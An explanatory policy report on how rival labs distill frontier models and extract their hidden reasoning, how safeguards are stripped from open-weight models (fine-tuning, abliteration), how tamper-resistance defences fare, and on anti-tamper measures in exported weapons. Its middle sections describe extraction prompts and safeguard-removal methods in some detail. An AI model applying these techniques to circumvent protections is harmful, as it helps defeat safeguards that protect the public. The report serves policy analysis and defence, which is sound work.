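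A laboratory that buys those logs doesn't need to query Claude itself. Anthropic says that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, trained on transcripts bought from data vendors, and that MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller offering only Anthropic and OpenAI models. The requests in such logs come from people using the models for their own work, so they show none of the repetition that detection systems look for. The developer can still ban the reseller's accounts for breaking its regional rules, but it may never learn which laboratory bought the data.

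Resellers also make it harder to tell who is responsible for a campaign. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated ones. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, Alibaba moved to a second pool. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Uren expects American efforts to disrupt this market to have little effect because the market is too profitable.

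### Hiding the reasoning

Because developers cannot stop selling answers, much of their recent work is aimed at making those answers less useful for training other models. Claude now gives customers a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. API customers receive the full reasoning only in encrypted form, and they send it back with the next request so the model can continue from where it stopped.

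Moonshot and DeepSeek got around the encryption without breaking it. They saved the coded reference to Claude's reasoning, opened a new session, and asked Claude to write the reasoning out in full. This worked because Anthropic's service had to decrypt the reasoning for the model, which then repeated it. Another laboratory had Claude "translate" its earlier reasoning into other languages.

Anthropic's main answer is a feature described on its help page *Preserved thinking*. When a customer sends back a block of encrypted reasoning, the API now checks that the instructions, tools and earlier messages are the same ones that produced it. If they have changed, the request fails or, if the customer has chosen that option, goes through without the reasoning. On several recent models, only the account that created a block or a linked account can use it, so a distiller can't move its collected blocks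 to new accounts after a ban.

Classifiers also screen for attempts to extract the reasoning. According to 许, the classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1 per cent of honest requests, and Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt. Accounts that make repeated attempts get tighter usage limits. Since 24 September Anthropic has also charged for requests that its more accurate safeguards block, which makes repeated experiments more expensive.

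Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, estimates that these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If the cut applied evenly to a campaign the size of Alibaba's, 90 per cent would leave about 15 million exchanges, almost as many as in the whole February disclosure, while 99 per cent would leave 1.5 million. The estimate also has a narrow basis, as Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic describing "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers". Distillers can still copy the final answers, which customers are paying for, and Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects.

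OpenAI has reported a similar improvement. In its internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. However, a distiller needs only one technique that keeps working. One laboratory sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and then used the few that worked in a larger campaign. At a success rate of 0.2 per cent, 12,000 attempts would produce about 24 successes. OpenAI would have to notice and block those before anyone could use them at scale.

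Better defences at one company can also send distillers to another. Zhipu first tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, which they considered less well protected.

### The burden on honest customers

These defences also affect customers who are not copying anything. Many programs edit a conversation as it goes along, for example by shortening old messages to save money or adding a tool halfway through. Preserved thinking can make those requests fail until the developer rewrites the program. Customers can drop the affected reasoning instead, but Anthropic warns that this may greatly increase the number of tokens the model produces, which customers pay for. Preserved thinking at first applied only to accounts created since 31 August 2026,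 but on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 it applies to every API account.

At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, a company that sends a million requests a month could have up to 1,000 wrongly blocked, and it would now pay for them. Someone who lives in a supported country but has a suspicious-looking connection may have to prove their identity or lose their account.

Hidden reasoning also makes models harder to supervise. O'Shei argues that customers who let an AI agent work on its own need to see its intermediate steps, because these often show the first sign of a problem. A summary of those steps may leave that sign out.

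More troublingly, the three agencies proposed that developers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. This could hurt a distiller more than a ban, since the distiller might train on bad data for weeks before noticing. But as The Next Web points out, a customer whom the developer wrongly suspects would also get worse answers and have no way to know. A customer who is wrongly banned can at least appeal.

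Blocking distillers also costs the developer money. Anthropic says it has turned away "meaningful" revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. A competitor that does nothing keeps those customers, so each company has a reason to leave the problem to others. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* argues for sanctions because technical defences impose no penalty on a laboratory that gets past them.

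### How much distillation explains

The three agencies consider distillation central to the progress of Chinese AI. They argue that DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data the company took from American models. A US official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Anthropic made a slightly weaker claim in February, saying that the advances of the three laboratories depended "in significant part" on American models.

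Lambert thinks distillation helps but isn't crucial. He argued in February that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model, but he took the much larger numbers for Moonshot and MiniMax more seriously. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimated that the two had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in one of the main training sets for Olmo 3. That much data could meaningfully improve the later stages of training. But Chinese laboratories also publish strong research on reinforcement learning, which they have to do on their own models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers gave Reuters a similar view, crediting engineering, algorithms, data and model design as well as distillation.

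The later figures weaken part of Lambert's case. DeepSeek's traffic in July was no longer negligible, and Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens at the length Lambert assumes. Even at 1,000 tokens each, they would total 151 billion, more than seven times the Olmo set. But the volume of data is a poor measure of its effect. Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary research and programming, and a million repetitive answers may improve a student model less than 10,000 well-chosen ones.

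Measuring how much the American models' answers helped would require training the same Chinese model twice, once with those answers and once without. Only the laboratories could do this, and they have no reason to publish the result. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's experiments with its own student models, which show that distillation can produce large gains in programming and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. The experiments do not show how much Alibaba or Moonshot would have achieved by other means.

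The evidence so far suggests that distillation has saved Chinese laboratories time and computing power, especially in programming and using software tools. It does not support the claim that they needed distillation to build competitive models. Lambert regards access to American models as a substitute for some of the chips that Chinese companies can't buy, and much easier to get than smuggled hardware. He still thinks restricting chips would do far more than trying to restrict distillation, which he considers almost impossible to prevent.

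The new defences may provide a rough test of whether distillation was the main cause of Chinese progress. If it was, and Anthropic and OpenAI have cut off most of the reasoning that distillers were collecting, the gap should widen as laboratories release models trained after October 2026. Even then, the result would be hard to interpret, because the United States tightened its chip controls in November and distillers can still turn to less protected models.

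## Changing a model after it has been obtained

A rival that copies a model through its answers still has to train its own model, but someone who has downloaded, bought or stolen the weights can change the original directly. They can remove its safeguards or train it for a purpose the supplier has forbidden, and neither takes much data or computing power.

### Why the holder of the weights can remove safeguards

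A model stores the refusals it learned in training in the same weights as its knowledge of chemistry and programming, so the developer can't block changes to the refusals while allowing changes to the rest of the model.

Suppose that after safety training, a model refuses a request for malicious code 98 times in 100. The model can still write the code, because safety training has mostly changed how likely it is to begin a refusal rather than a compliant answer. Further training on examples of compliance makes the model more likely to comply, using the same kind of algorithm that the developer applied to the same weights to produce the refusals.

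*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 finding that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around abilities a model already has. Removing the wrapper is much easier than teaching a model the abilities.

Further training can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. In an experiment described in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026), a small Llama model refused 97.8 per cent of harmful prompts after further training on school mathematics problems, but only 49.6 per cent when the same training instead used a general collection of instructions and answers. Neither dataset is designed to remove safeguards. A company that trains a model to answer its customers' questions could therefore lose many of the refusals without noticing.

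### The cost of altering a model

Researchers found in 2023 that a model's safeguards can be removed cheaply. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (Shi, Chen and Shen, 2026) recounts the early results. One group removed them using a hundred malicious examples and an hour on a graphics processor. Another spent less than $200 to cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter model to about 1 per cent.

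O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text, then tried to teach them forbidden biology with 305 million more. The alteration took about 1/1,800 as much computation as the original training. It ran for 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost $136 at an assumed rental price of $4 per chip per hour. This task was also harder than removing refusals, because the models had to learn knowledge they lacked.

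A newer method, called abliteration, needs no further training. Refusals in many models depend heavily on one pattern of internal activity, which an edit to the weights can suppress. Young (2026) reports in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* that this takes a few hundred example prompts and a single graphics processor, and that automated tools for it are publicly available.

A state or a rich company could spend far more. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues considered an attacker with skilled staff and a seven-figure computing budget (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed that even this attacker could not have trained such a model from scratch, so most of the modified model's value would still have come from OpenAI's spending.

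Removing safeguards takes so little computation that rules based on how much computation a modification uses don't cover it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) points out that EU guidelines give new duties to someone who modifies a general-purpose model only if the modification is significant, and that removing safeguards takes too little computation to qualify. The American rule of January 2025 had the same gap. Training a model with a trillion weights on 305 million tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the extra training that BIS would have allowed on a published model.

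### How well removal works

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test so far. It tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, with up to 40 settings for each combination of model and method, and counted a result only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. An automatic judge rated the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that were compliant, specific and convincing.

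Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering. Among undefended models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the worst scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. The limit on lost ability matters because careless tampering can ruin a model. When the researchers removed the limit, one version of Qwen3-8B became very compliant but fell from 59 to 18 per cent on the knowledge test, which would make it a poor assistant for anyone.

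Most of those models were small, so the results might not apply to the models that governments worry about. The same researchers ran a few trials on larger models, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.93 after training on 64 harmful examples. Wallace and colleagues cut the refusal rate of gpt-oss-120b to nearly zero while keeping its score on a difficult science test.

Shi and colleagues applied abliteration to GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese model with 320 billion parameters. The usual form barely worked because newer large models have a different internal structure. An adapted version reduced refusals by 41 to 89 percentage points on seven sets of harmful prompts, with no detected loss of ability. Some refusals, mostly those concerning violence, sexual content and hate, remained after every edit they tried. These refusals are weak protection, because a determined attacker could combine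 the edit with other methods.

Young tested five pairs of older and newer models with 972 harmful prompts and found no general trend towards greater resistance to safeguard removal, although some people who remove safeguards think newer models resist it better. After the standard kinds of edit, the newer models kept between 1 percentage point fewer and 37 points more refusals than their predecessors. With a recent method that doesn't depend on a single pattern of activity, the range was 26 points fewer to 34 points more. Some developers may therefore have made removal harder, perhaps without intending to. The recent method was run only once per model, with a fixed search budget that an attacker could exceed.

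People who can't do any of this themselves can get ready-made versions. *Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 article in the journal CTC Sentinel, reports that stripped models circulate on the same public websites as the originals. Tech Against Terrorism put requests for help with terrorism to 27 models, including two whose safeguards had been deliberately removed. Those two complied with 89 and 100 per cent of the requests. Across the whole sample, models refused outright only 57 per cent of the time, even though the testers used no jailbreaks. Removing safeguards therefore makes less difference than it would if they worked well to begin with.

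Some models have few effective safeguards to remove. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British and American government institutes that test AI models, examined Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot AI released its weights and found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking.

### What a stripped model can do

Removing a model's refusals makes it comply with more unsafe requests but adds little to its capability. Young cites an experiment in which one such edit raised a model's unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 on a scale of 0 to 1, while its score on security tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. The danger of an altered model therefore depends mainly on how capable the original was.

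Wallace and colleagues also tried to make gpt-oss-120b more capable by training it further on biology, with web browsing, and on hacking contests. Its biology results improved substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing. Overall, it still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time. Other open-weight models did about as well as the unaltered gpt-oss-120b on most of the biology tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that outsiders could enhance the model's harmful abilities, but reports that OpenAI's own attempts did not reach the level of risk the company classifies as "High".

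OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion, since it wanted to release the model, but it used its best training methods, which few outsiders could match. Most developers publish no comparable test. The bigger problem is that the result describes a model from August 2025 and can't be assumed to hold for stronger ones. In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a small corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulation had no active defenders, and the best American models did considerably better. Still, anyone with enough computers can now run K3 and train it further.

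### Training that anticipates tampering

Releasing a model's weights would be less risky if developers could make its safeguards survive further training. In one method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), the developer repeatedly simulates a short period of hostile fine-tuning during safety training and measures how harmful the resulting model is. The algorithm then adjusts the original weights so that the model would still refuse harmful requests after the same attack. The developer also trains the model on ordinary text to keep it useful.

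Another method, SEAM, sets a model's weights so that adjustments that would make it more harmful also damage its general ability. An attacker who tampers with the model should end up with one that complies with harmful requests but performs poorly.

Developers of such defences have often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that, when other researchers attacked the defences, the best result was only several hundred steps. The difference is understandable, because developers tend to test a defence against attacks like those they trained it on, whereas an attacker can look for one they left out.

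Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found such an omission in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. TAR and SEAM assume that the attacker will train the model, so the researchers tried methods that involve no training, including abliteration. The table shows the share of harmful prompts, from two standard sets, that three versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model answered.

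| Version of the model | BeaverTails, before and after the edit | AdvBench, before and after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safeguards | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% |
| SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% |
| TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% or 68% |

These figures somewhat overstate the attacker's success, because Kuo and colleagues made 96 edited versions of each model and counted a prompt as answered if any version answered it. But ten well-chosen versions achieved 85 per cent of the full effect on average. TAR clearly held up better than SEAM, but it is uncertain how much better, because the paper gives two figures for TAR on AdvBench and two very different ones, 33 and 77 per cent, on a third set of prompts.

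TAR also makes models much less capable. Hossain and colleagues found that a TAR-protected Llama model scored about 18 per cent on their general knowledge test before any tampering, compared with about 45 per cent for the unprotected model. Some of the loss came from failing to follow the required answer format, but most of it came from wrong answers. After tampering, the protected model was only slightly less harmful than an unprotected one. Two other defences reduced Llama models' scores to between 7 and 9 per cent, about what random guessing would score on the test's ten-option questions. A developer could hardly sell such a model, and users who wanted an open-weight model would download a different one.

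Defences did better against weaker attacks. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attacker to 64 training steps and made only 2 per cent of the training data harmful, one carefully adjusted defence cut the harmfulness score of a Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence could help a developer that trains models on its customers' behalf, since the developer can limit the training and inspect the data, but nobody can impose those limits on an outsider who has a copy of the weights.

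To make models harder to tamper with, Kuo and colleagues added abliteration to the attacks simulated in training, which lowered the success of their own methods by 10 to 20 per cent. Young describes an approach that lets the attacker remove the refusals but trains the model to give false answers to dangerous questions. An attacker who can't check the answers might waste months on them, but so might a legitimate researcher whose question the model mistakes for a dangerous one.

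### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusal training hides knowledge that the model still has. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to prevent models from learning about biological threats. They removed related documents from the training data and trained models from scratch on the rest.

Checking hundreds of millions of documents with a large model would take a lot of computation, so the researchers filtered them in two stages. A simple program looked for words from a list of technical terms and passed about nine-tenths of the documents without further review. A small AI classifier examined the rest and discarded those that seemed dangerous. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training. In a stricter version, they skipped the classifier and removed everything the word list had flagged, about 8 per cent of the main training documents.

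Both kinds of filtered model did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on questions about biological threats. When those questions were not multiple choice, the filtered models scored close to chance. They withstood 10,000 steps of hostile training on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what the best earlier defences had withstood. Ordinary training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid a competing defence that suppresses knowledge after training.

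O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not a large amount in absolute terms. An attacker who can manage a hundred steps can usually manage thousands at little extra cost. They expect good data to be harder to obtain. The dataset and questions they used cover relatively harmless substitutes for the real information and cost more than $200,000 to produce. The need for such data should hold back an amateur, but a government with its own weapons scientists already has the documents and the experts. Filtering therefore does much less to stop the foreign states that export controls mainly target.

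An attacker can also put the missing information into the prompt. In one experiment, filtered models given a passage containing the answer used it about as readily as the unfiltered one. Combining filtering with the competing defence prevented this, but no model withstood an attacker who both retrained it and supplied the passage. Someone who can find the right passage may not need the model to interpret it, though a model that can search and combine many sources would still save time.

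Filtering seems to work for precise facts that appear in a small part of the training data. It has not made models reliably less willing to help with harmful requests or produce abusive content, since neither requires specialised knowledge. It is also unlikely to work for hacking, because a model that can find and repair flaws in software has learned most of what it needs to exploit them. A developer would have to remove a great deal of ordinary programming text, and the model would lose the programming ability that is one of the main reasons people buy it.

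Filtering the training data made the models only slightly less useful on the tests O'Brien and colleagues ran, but those tests don't measure what a virologist or vaccine developer would lose. The models were also small and had not been trained as chatbots. Partial filtering may achieve little. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data it used for gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology as a similar one trained without the reduction. Developers also have to choose filtering before training begins, so it can't change models that people have already downloaded.

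### Why nobody can check a "do not modify" condition

Because technical protection is incomplete, a supplier or government may use the licence to forbid the customer from altering the model. But enforcing this condition depends on someone finding out when the customer breaks it.

Suppose an American developer sells a model's weights to a Brazilian hospital group on condition that the group doesn't alter them. A year later, an inspector computes a digital fingerprint of the file, a short number that changes if any weight changes, and finds that it matches the original. This proves that the group still has an unaltered copy, but it could be running an altered copy elsewhere. It could also have stored its changes in a small separate file that the software combines with the original weights when the model starts, which would leave the main file's fingerprint unchanged.

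An inspector could check whether a hospital has altered its copy of a model by questioning the running model and seeing whether it refuses the requests it should. But if the hospital knows which questions come from the inspector, it can send them to the original model and everyone else's to the altered one. Even an honest hospital might fail the test, because training the model on its own medical records may have accidentally weakened the refusals. The developer could ban all further training, but customers often want the weights so that they can adapt them. Secure hardware that loads only an approved version would help, as long as nobody bypassed its protections.

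The supplier of an open-weight model doesn't even know whom to inspect. Gomes notes that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosted more than two million by 2025, and that users increasingly publish modified versions. Compressed models run on home computers without a continuing connection to the developer. The developer may learn of a breach if someone posts an altered model under a recognisable name. It can ask the website to remove the model, but copies already downloaded will keep working.

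When a developer serves a model only through an API, it runs the computers and so controls how the model is modified. Many developers still let customers adapt a model through a fine-tuning service. The customer uploads examples, and the developer screens them, trains the model and keeps the new weights on its own servers. Before anyone uses the altered model, the developer can test whether it still refuses harmful requests and add the usual filters. Hossain and colleagues point out that defences that act during or after fine-tuning work only when a provider controls the process.

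That control has limits too. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers weakened the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through its own fine-tuning service, using ten examples and less than $0.20. Other researchers have shown that customers can disguise harmful training data so that it passes the provider's screening. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) therefore describes the removal of safeguards as a problem for closed models too, but one that becomes irreversible and far cheaper to exploit once the weights are public. The provider of a closed model can delete a harmful alteration if it discovers one, close the customer's account, and check its records of what the customer did.

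For a government, how a model is delivered therefore matters more than how the licence is worded. A condition against modification is much more effective when the developer keeps the weights, because once the customer has them, it depends largely on the customer choosing to comply.

### Military adaptation of open-weight models

In the best-known breach of such a condition, Chinese researchers built a military question-answering tool called ChatBIT from one of Meta's Llama models, Reuters reported in November 2024. Some of the researchers were from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company said the army had no permission. But the researchers had already described their work in a paper that June, and Meta had no way to take the model back.

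The paper is good evidence that people working for the Chinese military adapted an American model, but weak evidence that the army gained much from it. The model had 13 billion parameters and was already outdated. The researchers trained it on about 100,000 military dialogues. The experiments on safeguards show that this is plenty to change how a model responds, but it is a small amount to train it for professional work. The researchers said ChatBIT performed better than some other models, but did not explain how they measured this. Reuters found no confirmation that the army had put the model into service.

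American contractors have also adapted Llama for military use, but with Meta's permission. Days after the ChatBIT report, Meta changed its policy to allow US national security agencies and their suppliers to use Llama. Scale AI, which prepares training data, announced Defense Llama, a version of Llama 3 adapted for tasks such as planning operations. The announcement is poor evidence of how well Defense Llama works in the field, because Scale AI is describing its own product.

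More recent Chinese examples use Chinese models. In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek to carry out support tasks autonomously. Reuters later found DeepSeek named in Chinese military procurement notices, along with patents and research papers on uses such as planning and target recognition. Procurement notices are better evidence than patents because they show that a military unit intended to spend money. Neither shows that a working system reached soldiers, or how much the language model contributed to it. DeepSeek released its R1 model under a licence that doesn't forbid military use, so these projects may not have broken any licence condition.

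The public record probably misses the most important cases. ChatBIT became known because its makers wanted academic credit, and Norinco's vehicle became known because the company wanted customers. An army that downloaded the same weights and adapted them on its own computers would have no reason to tell anyone, and the model's developer would see at most an anonymous download.

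## AI software in exported weapons

A developer that sells access to a model can close the customer's account, but a company that sells an armed drone hands over the machine with the software inside it. The buyer, or an enemy who recovers the drone, can take it apart, read its memory chips and try out changes for as long as they like. Some models in data centres are protected by requiring a chip to get a key from the developer before it can load the weights. The drone's maker can't rely on this because a drone has to start and fly where jamming blocks its radio, so it must carry its keys on board.

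### Autonomy on the US Munitions List

The State Department licenses arms exports using a catalogue called the US Munitions List. The department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), a rule that revised the list, describes it as covering weapons with an inherently military function and other items that give an important military or intelligence advantage. Four entries deal directly with autonomy. The first three below come from eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, and the fourth took effect with the State Department's rule in September 2025.

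| Subject | What the entry covers |
|---|---|
| Drone swarms | Control systems that let drones, without human input, avoid one another, fly in formation and adapt to changing threats or, if armed, coordinate their targeting |
| Evasion | Flight controls that change an aircraft's course to reduce the danger from hostile threats, without input from a pilot or operator |
| Underwater teams | Autonomous systems that let underwater vehicles or seabed devices sense and engage targets together |
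| Large underwater vehicles | Vehicles above 3,000 pounds that can run for more than 24 hours, or travel more than 70 nautical miles, without human interaction |

These entries describe what a system can do, so they don't go out of date when developers learn to train models with less computation. They can be hard to apply to borderline cases. The aircraft in a drone light show also fly in formation, but they normally follow a script written in advance, so the show's software is probably not a swarming system. A version that let the aircraft rearrange themselves around an unexpected threat might count as one.

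Whether a single weapon is on the list doesn't depend on whether a human decides to fire it. An armed drone is listed whether a person or a program chooses the target. In a Federal Register notice (2025), the State Department takes the same approach to ground vehicles, explaining that the type of control is irrelevant to whether a vehicle is listed, so an armoured vehicle stays on the list when software replaces the driver.

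The munitions rules are much stricter than the commercial ones. Exporters need a licence or an exemption for almost every destination, including most allies, and the buyer needs American consent to pass the weapon on or change its end use. The rules also cover "defense services", so an American engineer who helps a foreign customer modify a listed weapon may need approval even without sending software. Most commercial software, by contrast, needs no licence for most countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) also eased its controls on certain civil drones in January. A general program for recognising objects in video normally falls under the commercial rules, or outside them if its author has published it.

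### What sellers leave out

The simplest protection is to sell a weaker version of the weapon. The United States reviews some 7,000 foreign military sales a year to decide whether to release the technology, according to *Technology Release and Foreign Disclosure* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. A fighter with stealth, night vision and satellite positioning may need approval from a separate group of specialists for each technology. If one group refuses, officials often try to change the request or the equipment, for example by substituting another radio, until everyone can agree.

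A maker can weaken the export version of its software in two ways. It can ship the full program with some functions switched off, which is cheap because every customer gets the same code, but a buyer who finds the switch can turn them back on. Or it can remove the functions, so that a buyer who wants them has to write them. For a target recogniser, removing functions could mean training a separate model on data that excludes certain types of ship or aircraft.

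Reviewers also have to consider later updates. One official told GAO that more than 70 per cent of cases continue an existing sale, including updates to technology the country already has, and that officials approve these cases under existing policy. This saves time, but a software update can change what a weapon does without visibly changing the weapon, so treating it as a continuation is safe only if someone checks what the new software adds.

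Sellers usually keep the source code as well. In March 2025 the Dutch government told parliament that it did not have the source code for all its American weapons, which include Apache helicopters and Patriot missiles. The Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Nordkamp (GroenLinks-PvdA) aan de Minister van Defensie* (2025), the official record of the answers, gives three reasons: the manufacturers would charge a great deal for a licence, American law restricts access, and the Dutch forces often lack the skills to maintain such software.

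Withholding source code protects a neural network less than it protects an ordinary program, because someone who extracts the weights can retrain them without the maker's source code.

The maker can use digital signatures to stop a buyer from running altered software. It signs the approved program's digital fingerprint with a secret key that never leaves its premises, and a chip in the weapon holds the matching public key. The chip checks the signature each time the weapon starts. An altered program has a different fingerprint, which the buyer can't sign without the secret key, so the chip won't run it.

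The buyer could still steal the key, find a flaw in the checking program, or replace the computer. Replacing the computer is not feasible on a modern fighter, because the new one would need millions of lines of software to work with the radar, engine and weapons. On a small drone, it may take only a cheap circuit board and free flight-control software.

### The Pentagon's anti-tamper policy

The US military has had a formal policy since 1999 for protecting technology in weapons that others may obtain. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), applies to weapons for American forces and to exports that contain "critical program information", roughly the technology whose loss would make a weapon less effective or shorten its useful life. It aims to prevent or delay countermeasures, unintended technology transfer, and alteration of the weapon as a result of reverse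 engineering. The Air Force, which manages the policy for all the services, must confirm that a weapon meets the requirements before it is exported.

The policy has four aims: deter, impede, detect and respond. According to the Department of Defense's *What Is Anti Tamper*, impeding means delaying an attacker, and a response can be any action or penalty that follows detection. Encrypted software can delay an attacker, as can opaque coatings that damage a chip when scraped off. A sensor that detects an open case can trigger a response, such as erasing the keys. The Department of State considers self-destruct features on underwater vessels valuable enough to be a reason for control, because they keep an enemy from recovering and studying the vessel.

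None of these measures makes a weapon impossible to copy. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2004), an audit of the policy's early years, says the techniques "will not prevent exploitation" and are meant to delay or discourage it. The audit also found that programme managers struggled to add the techniques. One programme expected its unit cost to rise by 10 per cent. Another estimated that protecting two technologies would cost $87 million and might take five years, and planned to protect them only if the government approved the weapon for export.

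Some measures damaged the equipment. In one programme a protective coating caused malfunctions, and a national laboratory's attempted fix melted key components. The contractor eventually developed a coating that worked. Another programme couldn't get the technique it needed in time, so American personnel were to keep the equipment in a locked room whenever it was used abroad.

Managers also disagreed about what needed protection. One listed 400 critical technologies in a system, and an intelligence agency cut the list to about 50. Another decided that none was needed because none of the critical technology was classified. Yet that programme had lost an estimated 30 systems in military operations, and the Pentagon had reported attempts to reverse engineer the technology.

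Four years later, GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008) found that one programme could still protect a technology that another left exposed, so an adversary would only need to study the unprotected weapon. Of five programmes that had reached the stage of choosing measures, four had trouble deciding how much protection was enough. The Pentagon later issued guidelines and created a two-day course, and GAO closed its two recommendations as implemented.

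Those audits are old, and management may well have improved since. GAO examined how managers applied the policy but did not test whether the protections were sufficient. Details of individual measures are usually classified, so there is little public evidence of how long they would delay a well-equipped foreign laboratory.

### Captured and altered drones

The best-known public test involved an RQ-170, an American stealth reconnaissance drone that came down in Iran. In December 2011 Iran displayed the drone almost intact. It later broadcast video that it said came from the drone's memory, and in 2014 it unveiled what it called a copy. In February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone in Israeli airspace, and Israeli officers said its design was based on the RQ-170.

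This is good evidence that Iran copied the shape well enough to fly it, about six years after the capture, but weak evidence that it reproduced the sensors or control software, since the claims about decoding the drone came from a government with good reason to exaggerate. The United States has copied an Iranian weapon too. In December 2025 it deployed LUCAS, a cheap attack drone that American officials said they had developed by reverse engineering a Shahed-136.

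The Aviationist's *No, You Can’t Just ‘Jailbreak’ the F-35* (2026) says that people who capture advanced aircraft have mostly wanted to study the materials, engines and aerodynamics, and that as far as anyone knows, taking over the software was never the main goal. Because the hardware is worth studying, American and British forces spent heavily to recover F-35s that crashed at sea in 2021 and 2022. But the article acknowledges that older aircraft depended less on software.

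AI gives an enemy another reason to examine an exported weapon's software. With the weights of a target recogniser, an enemy can test thousands of camouflage patterns on a computer until it finds one that makes the recogniser mistake a tank for a lorry. The enemy does not need to build a copy of the weapon to do this, and the maker may then have to retrain the recogniser in every weapon already in service.

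Owners have altered consumer drones much more easily. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market, programmed its drones to stay below a maximum height and out of restricted areas such as airports. In 2017 owners found they could switch off these limits through hidden settings in DJI's own maintenance program. DJI released updates to prevent this, but some owners kept or reinstalled the older software. During the war in Ukraine, Russian programmers distributed altered DJI software, known as "1001", that removed the limits for soldiers. DJI had suspended business in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but the suspension did not affect drones already there.

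### The dispute over the F-35's software

In February 2026 Gijs Tuinman, then the Dutch state secretary for defence, discussed on a podcast what the Netherlands could do if it wanted to upgrade its American F-35 fighters without American support. "You can jailbreak an F-35 just like an iPhone," he said, in a translation quoted in Trevithick's *F-35 Software Could Be Jailbreaked Like An iPhone* (2026). He meant "jailbreak" in the older sense of removing a manufacturer's restrictions so that a device will run other software. He gave no details, and The Aviationist's *Dutch Defence Secretary Boldly Claims F-35 Software Could Be ‘Jailbroken’* (2026) notes that outsiders can't verify the claim.

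In its longer reply, The Aviationist argues that the Dutch would need more than the aircraft itself to jailbreak the F-35. They would probably also need the signing and encryption keys, the tools that build the software, the systems that test it with the rest of the jet, and a trusted way to load it. Because the F-35's design is classified, the argument relies on how engineers normally secure military aircraft. It suggests that an easy jailbreak is very unlikely, but doesn't rule out a flaw that someone in the Dutch air force knows about.

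Ken Munro, a security researcher quoted in TechSpot's *Dutch defense chief claims F-35 could be "jailbroken like an iPhone"*, points out that outside researchers can't buy an F-35, so its flaws are unlikely to become public. By contrast, anyone can buy several iPhones or DJI drones and break them while looking for a weakness. The lack of a known F-35 jailbreak is therefore poor evidence that none is possible.

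Even a successful jailbreak would leave the Dutch dependent on the United States for mission data. This data describes enemy air defences and other threats, and the aircraft's computers use it to plan a route that avoids detection. Trevithick reports that almost all F-35s receive software updates and mission data through an American-run network. The Netherlands keeps some of its reprogramming work separate for privacy, but the work still takes place in the United States. Israel is the only country known to have won the right to install its own software and operate outside the network. *Will Lockheed's F-35 become a casualty of Donald Trump?* (2025), a comment from the British defence research institute RUSI, also stresses that many customers depend on mission data.

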